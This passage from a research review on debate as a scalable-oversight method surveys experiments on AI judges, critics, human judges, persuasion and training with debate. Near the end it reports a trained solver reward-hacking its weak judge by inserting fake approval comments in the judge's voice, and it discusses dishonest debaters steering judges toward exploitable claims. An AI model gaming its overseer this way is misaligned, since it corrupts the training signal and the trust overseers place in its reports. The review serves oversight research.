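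Debate researchers replied that debate can have this advantage too, since developers could train a model to choose the answer it is most likely to win a debate with. They argued that the fair comparison is therefore between open consultancy and open debate. They had assigned sides at random to measure how much useful information the judge gets from each method, because differences between methods are hard to see when a judge can score well just by deferring to the model. Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy makes sense for this purpose.

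Another reply disputed the assumption that c(right) is larger. How convincing an argument is depends on whether anyone answers it. A non-expert who hears only one side might accept a plausible argument either that √3 is rational or that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two arguments. If the false argument is more convincing in consultancy, an open consultant can defend the false answer every time, whereas a consultant assigned a random side defends it only half the time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought only experiments could show when and on which tasks this starts to matter.

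The right baseline for debate depends on the research question. Comparing debate with ordinary consultancy tests whether an opponent helps the judge resist a false argument. Comparing it with open consultancy tests whether debate is worth using when a developer could just ask one model for its answer.

### Letting the model choose its side

Kenton and colleagues used their existing transcripts to compare the open versions of consultancy and debate. They kept the consultancies in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro chose by itself. In each debate, they marked the debater with that answer as the protagonist. The other debater argued against it, even when it was right. Gemini's choice was right on 84 percent of the text-only questions with nothing hidden from the judge and 71 percent of the image questions.

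In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they followed the model's choice less often, catching many more of its wrong answers but also rejecting somewhat more of its right ones. Since right answers were much more common, the judges' overall accuracy did not improve. When a text was hidden from the judges, they scored higher in open consultancy than in open debate. When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

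By these figures, open consultancy is better for someone who just wants correct answers, but debate is better for training. If a judge approves right and wrong answers equally often, training on its verdicts won't steer the model towards right ones. However, these consultants had not been trained to convince the judge, so the experiment doesn't test Roger's claim that such training would lead them to choose correct answers.

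*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a measure that fits the training question better than accuracy does. This measure, the agent score difference, shows how strongly a protocol favours truth-telling over deception. In a simple version, it is the average score a model earns by arguing for right answers minus the average it earns by arguing for wrong ones.

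Suppose 84 percent of a model's answers are right. A judge who accepts all of them is 84 percent accurate, but the score difference is zero because the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. A judge who accepts 70 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones is only 70 percent accurate, but the model gains 40 percentage points of approval by being right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also argue that the existing debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols. A score difference can be calculated for any method that ends by scoring the model.

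### A critic for programs and puzzles

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested open debate with newer models on tasks where a program could check the result. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a competitive programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the solution, decided whether it agreed, and explained why. The two copies then exchanged rebuttals, and a weaker judge accepted or rejected the solution. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

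In earlier experiments, Elasky and Nakasako also had two models each propose a solution. They gave up on this format because the models had no incentive to engage with each other when the judge assessed only their final answers.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines two scores between 0 and 1:

F1 for right answers = 2 × (right answers accepted) / (all right answers + all answers accepted)

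F1 for wrong answers = 2 × (wrong answers rejected) / (all wrong answers + all answers rejected)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for right answers and the F1 for wrong answers, so a judge can't score well on it by approving everything. If 60.8 percent of the solutions are right and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 60.8 percent, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, because its F1 is 0.756 for right answers and zero for wrong ones.

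The first version of the study covered five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three of them, debate beat open consultancy by 0.14 to 0.16 in macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The other two pairings, both on programming, showed no significant difference. One of the gains shrank from 0.14 to about 0.07 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The original wording had urged scepticism, which made the judge reject many correct programs in consultancy.

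In the successful pairings, debate mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. One problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree has n nodes, and each of the n − 1 others has one. The proposer's program ruled out s only if it was smaller than n, so it wrongly treated values from n to 2n − 2 as possible.

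Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out the true minimum and gave a case that broke the program. The judge then derived the minimum for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and rejected the program.

A correct objection didn't always help. In one of the failed pairings, the critic noticed that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks that wrongly attributed a special rule for n = 0 to the program, and confidently dismissed the objection.

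### When the critic helps

The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, including the two in which debate failed, so this alone does not explain the successes. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to succeed. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them.

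Both conditions held in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The researchers also read a selection of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict. In the successful pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 91 percent of debates. In the failed pairings, the judges checked less often when they heard from a critic. The rate fell from 82 percent in consultancy to 31 percent in debate for one judge, and from 67 to 53 percent for the other.

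In all five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results can't show which one matters, or whether both simply reflect stronger models. Elasky and colleagues describe the first condition as a good explanation of their own results rather than an established law. They suggest that developers test both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate. This is sensible for programming, but developers most need oversight on tasks where they would struggle to label examples.

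Rebuttals did not help the judges in the successful pairings. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges who saw the whole exchange, and their verdicts matched 94 to 99 percent of the time. Once a judge had a specific objection and had checked it, further argument rarely changed the verdict. For labelling answers, one independent critique was therefore as good as a debate and required less computation. Rebuttals might still matter when developers train the debaters, which this experiment did not test.

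### Was it a debate, and did it help?

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections to the study. The first was that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly, because it rewards a judge for giving a more even mix of verdicts. Suppose half the answers are right and two judges decide at random. The one who accepts half the answers gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while the one who accepts 90 percent gets only about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, so it might score lower than debate for this reason alone.

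Elasky and colleagues conceded this flaw in their draft and checked how much it mattered. In the successful programming pairing, the judge accepted 79 percent of solutions in debate and 86 percent in consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would differ by about one point, far less than the measured gap. They also calculated Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. It is zero for any judge who decides at random, however often that judge accepts. Debate still did significantly better on this measure, so the objection doesn't account for the result.

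The second objection was that a critic who can agree with the proposer is hardly an adversary, so the set-up is closer to a grader with extra help than to a debate. The authors accepted that their format was collaborative. They chose it because they wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, and an opponent who must attack even correct solutions would be at a disadvantage. The online post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* likewise argues that realistic versions of debate should let both debaters propose the same answer.

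But the objection limits what the experiment can show, because Irving and colleagues proposed debate for models that might lie to win, and here nothing rewarded the critic for misleading the judge. Elasky and colleagues plan to train debaters both in a strict contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in a looser game, where debaters who agree would earn nothing, or lose reward if both were wrong.

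A June 2026 rewrite of the paper added three pairings on competition maths. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairings. The last column shows the score for a judge who saw the solution without any speeches defending or attacking it.

| Task, stronger model and judge | Full debate | Solution and critic's opening | Full consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
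| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Programs, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Programs, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Programs, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

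The authors count five pairings as successes, the original three and two on maths. In these five, debate beat consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in plain accuracy. In the other three, the differences were not significant.

The maths results look less impressive in the last column. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points of macro-F1 but did no better than showing the judge the solution alone. Debate came out ahead of consultancy only because the consultant's speeches had made the judge worse. With the larger Qwen models, the 15-point gain on maths falls to about 5 points when measured against the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that full consultancy led weaker judges to agree with wrong answers much more often than the solution alone did. Even open consultancy can therefore be too easy a baseline, since a developer could leave out the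 consultant's speeches. Debate clearly beats the solution alone in three pairings, the two on puzzles and one on programming.

In the revised account, the authors are also less confident that judges check what critics tell them. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But the authors now think judges probably often just approved the critic's verdict, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. If so, much of the benefit comes from having a better model decide, and the judge offers little protection when that model is wrong. The judge and critic also came from the same developer in every pairing, so they may share blind spots.

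### Experts who may change their minds

Most of these experiments used free-form debate, in which the debaters can build their arguments as they like. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine its limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. One alternative is to let the experts change their positions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two different models look for the "crux", the point on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gave the final answer.

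The test used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right at first. Averaged over two pairs of experts and two weak judges, the results were:

| What the judge had | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6 |
| A debate between the two experts | 49.2 |
| Separate arguments from the two experts | 57.0 |
| A discussion aimed at agreement | 62.1 |

Debate did very badly here. Since one of the two experts was always right at the start, picking one at random would have scored 50 percent. Discussion did better, but the better expert in each pair averaged 64.6 percent alone, so a judge who knew which model to trust would not have needed the discussion. The results also varied by pair, with discussion scoring 13 points higher than separate arguments for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking but about 3 points lower for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

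Discussion helped the weakest judges most. The theory behind the protocol explains why:

accuracy ≈ P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree) × q

In a debate the experts never agree, so accuracy roughly equals the chance that the judge picks the right one of two conflicting answers. A judge who can't follow the arguments picks correctly half the time, and gains from discussion if the experts settle on the truth more often than that. A judge who picks correctly 80 percent of the time would lose by accepting an agreement that is right only 62 percent of the time. When Jiang and colleagues varied the judge for GPT-4o and Claude, discussion beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed by about 3 points with stronger ones.

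However, this is barely supervision, because both pairs of experts agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Nearly all of its mistakes therefore came from accepting a false answer the experts had agreed on, often after one of them had given up the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts reason honestly. Two dishonest models could immediately agree on a false answer, and a judge like this one would almost certainly accept it.

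## Prior beliefs and persuasion in human judges

A debate with a human judge rewards the truth only if people can recognise the better case. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should study this with people playing every role, rather than wait for models that could debate. They expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who changes their mind when someone exposes the bias could reach better verdicts than they would alone. But if a judge welcomes any evidence for what they already believe, debaters will learn to supply it, true or not. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell called this an intuition and warned that the threshold might differ widely between questions.

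In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge sided with the dishonest expert because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest expert could easily have corrected it, but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout.

Experiments with QuALITY can't show how debate works on judges who already have an opinion. Nobody has a view on whether a fictional space pilot is humble, and nearly all the judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues started close to 50 percent. A person supervising a model's answers about medicine or economics will often start somewhere else, and this matters even if they reason perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

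odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the evidence

Suppose the evidence in a debate favours the right answer by 3 to 1. A judge who starts undecided ends up 75 percent sure of it. A judge who starts 80 percent sure of the wrong answer gives the right one odds of 1 to 4. The debate raises those odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent, so this judge still chooses wrongly. A judge with confirmation bias, like the people whose research made them surer of GPT-4's wrong answers, would do even worse because they would also underrate the evidence.

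### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong opinions. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 with sceptical views. The judges assessed whether claims were true or false, before and after three rounds of either debate or ordinary consultancy with GPT-4o. The models could consult scientific sources, and the judges could ask questions. The final data covered 448 sessions of each kind.

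| Judges and form of help | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Overall, judges were right 70.1 percent of the time after debate and 60.0 percent after consultancy (p < 0.01). Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). The advantages differed because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate, while debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the groups (p = 0.13).

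The two groups also began with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views about COVID-19 had little effect on how accurately they judged these claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes in masks might wrongly reject it, and a skeptic might accept it for a bad reason. The experiment therefore shows that debate helps people with opposing views, but it is a weak test of whether debate can overcome a view that leads to the wrong answer.

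The judges' confidence in their first answers gives a more direct test. Debate corrected 61.5 percent of judges who were wrong but no more than 40 percent confident. It corrected 33.3 percent of those who were wrong and at least 70 percent confident. Consultancy corrected 41.9 percent of such confident judges, but the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. Debate more clearly helped judges keep right answers. Of the judges who began right and confident, 13.1 percent changed to the wrong answer after a debate and 26.7 percent after consultancy.

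Debate also improved calibration, though not to a good level. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if not. It was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50 percent would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

### Claims about little-known technologies

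Carro and colleagues built a stronger link between general beliefs and specific answers. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. For example, a person who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that US policy on them in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges in each condition to hold the wrong general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each, and each person judged only one debate.

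Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate (p = .028) but did not change significantly with consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate figures correspond to 38 and then 53 of 92 people. A 95 percent interval around the second figure runs from about 47 to 68 percent, so although people improved, the result doesn't establish that they did better than chance (50 percent) after the debate.

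Their low starting point also makes the rise look more impressive. If everyone had discarded their first answer and guessed, expected accuracy would have risen to 50 percent, a gain just over half as large as the one observed. The consultancy group started near 50 percent, so guessing would have done little to raise its score. I estimate from the sample sizes that the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores is well within what chance could produce.

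Carro and colleagues also tested whether what judges learn from a debate helps them answer a related question. After reading about aviation policy in the 1970s, for example, a judge had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People answered 58.4 percent of these second questions correctly, compared with 50.6 percent of the first ones. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate transfers, because this score is almost the same as the 57.6 percent scored by people who answered the question the debate was about. But the score was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the interval for the difference between the two scores runs from −15 to +13 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

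Confidence was more informative here than in the COVID-19 study. Of the people who had read a debate about the question they were judging, 61.3 percent were right, compared with 74 percent of those who were at least 75 percent confident. A developer could therefore get more accurate training data by discarding low-confidence verdicts, but would then have no data for many of the hardest questions.

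### People and models as judges

Both studies also tried AI judges, with apparently opposite results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge and had it decide as that person. With these personas, GPT-4o was right after 78.5 percent of debates, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers see this as a sign that AI judges with personas could supervise frontier models. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

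It is unclear why a persona helped. It does not seem to have made the model a better imitation of a person, since after debates GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9 percent of the time without a persona and 66.1 percent with one. The persona did not reproduce the biases of the person it described, so these judges are poor stand-ins for people in tests of how beliefs affect verdicts.

Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but mostly failed to help models. The table shows their results for judges without an assigned belief.

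| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Most of the models were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, probably because their training data included the facts. People gained more because they had more to learn, so the comparison doesn't show that they are better judges of arguments. Gemma's result is worrying because it is the weakest model in the table and the debate reduced its accuracy by about a third.

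The researchers also instructed models to hold a right or wrong general belief. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with the right belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with the wrong one. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the wrong belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. However, the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

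### Juries

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Irving and Askell pointed to Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns judges who decide independently and are each right with probability p. A majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability 0.61, the majority is right with probability 0.66. If each is right with probability 0.45, that falls to 0.43. Majority voting raises accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time and lowers it when each is right less than half the time, and larger juries strengthen both effects.

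Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read the same debates. With votes weighted by confidence, groups were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent after it (p = .028). Most of that rise is due to the debate rather than the voting, because the researchers counted votes both times. A fairer estimate of what voting added is about four points, since individuals scored 61.3 percent after a debate. Accuracy did not improve in the groups that discussed the debate, going from 63.0 percent before the discussion to 62.2 percent after it.

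Averages like these leave out the danger that led researchers to propose juries for debate. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), as Carro and colleagues describe it, argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, because debaters influence which small claim the judge finally decides. The result therefore depends on how the judge does on the worst claim a debater can reach. A judge who is right about 90 percent of such small claims may still be fooled in every debate by a dishonest debater who can steer towards the other 10 percent.

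A diverse jury could make those claims harder to find. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 10 percent of claims. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong about the same claim only 2.8 percent of the time. If they are all wrong about the same claims, the figure is 10 percent, and adding more judges who share those errors doesn't lower it. Even 2.8 percent may be enough for a debater who is good at steering the debate toward those claims.

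The results with AI panels fit the warning about shared errors. When Carro and colleagues used several copies of Claude Sonnet 4, panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In panels of three without that requirement, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, and judges in a minority were more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it.

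*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar limit with small models that judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three scored 89.61 percent and the best single judge 89.55 percent, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

Neither study tests the proposal itself. The diverse panels that Carro and colleagues used varied in persona as well as model, so the benefit may not come from using different models. The researchers also didn't test voting with these panels. More importantly, their debaters defended fixed statements and could not search for a claim that would fool the whole panel.

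### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Rhetoric can still sway judges who have no prior opinions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick: logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or an attempt to anchor the judge to an early piece of information. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no trick had a significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary bad rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

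Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so this compares two different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. Overall, judges were right only about half the time. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others, which suggests that instructions to judges might emphasise physical evidence.

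AI models are now also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far a conversation moved people's agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

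The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), more so than the number of accurate claims (R² = 0.75). People could hardly tell false claims from accurate ones, since the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the partner had lied (r = 0.05).

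The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This does little to help oversight, because a judge's verdict enters the training data before the effect fades.

These conversations were about policies, so they don't show whether people ended up closer to the truth. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi, et al.) used quiz questions with known answers. AI persuaders raised people's accuracy when they argued for right answers and lowered it when they argued for wrong ones, and they were more persuasive than paid humans in both cases. Persuasive skill therefore makes a lone adviser more useful if it defends the right answer and more harmful if it defends a wrong one.

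When a debater faces a copy of itself, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the value of persuasive skill depends on whether it helps the honest side more. The COVID-19 experiment allows a rough comparison of how an opponent affects each side. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer gave it up 60.5 percent of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one, but only about 13 percent of the time in a debate, where one side also argued for the wrong answer. Mainstream judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 77.5 percent of the time when a consultant argued for it, and about 43 percent of the time in a debate. The opponent therefore removed more than three quarters of the harm from persuasion and a little under half of the benefit.

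This is the best evidence in these studies that results from one-sided persuasion overstate the danger in a debate. But it comes from GPT-4o, a much weaker persuader than current models, and from claims on which scientific sources could support the honest side. Equal word limits would remove the advantage of saying more, but they might put the honest debater at a disadvantage, because a false claim can take one sentence to make and three to refute. If judges respond to the number of claims and can't tell which ones were refuted, the dishonest debater gains even against an equally able opponent.

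Debaters who know the judge could also tailor their arguments. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 debated people directly. When only GPT-4 had its opponent's personal details, it was more persuasive in 64.4 percent of the pairs where the two sides were not equally persuasive. When Rahman and colleagues told both debaters about an AI judge's persona, the judge's accuracy was 78.5 percent, compared with 77.3 percent when neither knew, so tailoring by both sides made almost no difference. None of these studies includes the same comparison with human judges, or with debaters trained over thousands of rounds to learn what a particular judge will believe.

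## Debate as a training signal

In most of these experiments, researchers did not train the debaters to persuade their judges. Debaters trained this way adapt to the judge, so a judge who was accurate on a fixed set of transcripts may become less accurate.

Training debaters to win over a judge can make a rare trick common. Suppose an ordinary speech wins half the time, and one speech in 100 uses a trick, such as an invented theorem, that wins 90 percent of the time. In a test on fixed transcripts, the trick hardly affects the judge's accuracy because it is rare. But if each round of training makes every kind of speech more or less common in proportion to how often it wins, the odds that a speech uses the trick grow by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 per round. After eight rounds, more than half of all speeches use it. An opponent can stop this by exposing the trick, but only if the judge believes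 the opponent, who is also learning what works on the judge.

Using debate as a training signal also changes the measure of success to how often the model's opening answer is right after training. The judge's accuracy matters only because it helps right answers receive more reward than wrong ones.

### Training debaters on stories

In 2023, Anthropic reported an early attempt to train debaters, using questions from QuALITY. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states that this attempt did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, and reports the first positive result. Its debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B that could read the story behind each question, and its judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that could not. The researchers first trained the judge on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments, because the unmodified model was overconfident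 and agreed with a lone consultant 72 percent of the time.

The debaters began by imitating old transcripts and then practised against themselves. Whenever the debater in training had to speak, a program sampled two speeches and played out the debate from each. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's answer. The model then learned to prefer the first speech to the second with probability

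P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

For example, if the first speech left the judge 10 percentage points more confident, the model should prefer it 67 percent of the time. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 percent. When the model debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after training than before (p < 10⁻⁶). Similar training raised the share of verdicts that consultants won from 36 to 50 percent, but the judge's accuracy was unrelated to the consultants' skill.

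Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Trained consultants quoted less, though the drop was barely significant, and 98 percent of the quotations in their second speech repeated ones from the first. Debaters' win rates with the trained judge correlated strongly with their win rates with an unmodified GPT-4o (r = 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned more about one judge's quirks.

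Two further comparisons show how little the debaters' replies to each other contributed. The figures are averages over the course of training.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68 |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72 |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate came from judges hearing both sides. The other two could come from the replies or from training against an opponent. The researchers assigned the debaters' answers, so training could improve their arguments but couldn't teach them to choose the right answer.

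### Selecting arguments instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, let the model write its own answers in a 2026 experiment that imitated training without changing any model. It applied best-of-*n* sampling to both sides of a debate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge then gave every pair a score J(a, c), its estimated probability that solution a was right after it had read critique c. With unlimited selection on both sides, the winning solution is the one with the highest value of

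min over c of J(a, c)

This is the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. Suppose one solution scores 0.9 against a typical critique but 0.2 against the most damaging one, while another scores 0.7 and 0.6. The first solution would score higher with a typical critic, but the second would score higher with a critic that chose the most damaging critique.

Adding 20 rebuttals to each critique brought the total to about 52,500 model calls per problem, which cost around $500. The main test therefore covered only 28 problems, which involved programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

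Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on programming, even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic reduced this judge hacking on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also beat a lone solver that was given as much extra text for reasoning, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. On proofs, the extra reasoning worked better than debate.

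Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. If the same were true in training, developers could use a fixed critic instead of training two players against each other. But the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit, and selection can't find strategies that the model would almost never produce, whereas reinforcement learning can reach them gradually.

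### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues are the most detailed study of debate under reinforcement learning. A single model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both solver and critic on competition-style maths problems. The solver wrote a solution and the critic argued against it, and the model could reason privately before each turn. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout training. It read both texts and decided whether the final answer was right. On its own, the judge solved about 67 percent of the test problems, slightly more than the solver did at first, but the solver soon overtook it.

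The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. To train both roles, the program picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it, completed the debate from each, and reinforced the versions that led to higher rewards. Kenton and colleagues also trained one solver without a critic, using the same kind of judge, and another with verified answers.

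They measured the judge's reliability by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong solutions. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all of them, along with 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85 percent and its MCC is 0.64. If the solver then learns to get 27 of the 30 wrong solutions accepted, accuracy falls only to 73 percent, but MCC falls to 0.27.

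Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, MCC remained stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. That peak was about two points higher than without a critic, an improvement that closed about 45 percent of the gap between training the solver alone and training with verified answers.

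Comparing peak accuracy understates the practical benefit of debate. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and would probably keep training the lone solver after its accuracy started to fall.

The two-point difference is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 percent, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They ran three experiments without a critic, four with a critic, and only one with verified answers. For debate, they also used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch for the solver, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in judge hacking.

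### How the lone solver fooled the judge

The lone solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, as if they had already approved the solution. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions when training was 30 percent complete, and in almost all by the 60 percent mark. The solver also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes said the problem was flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

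In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in numerical order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters.

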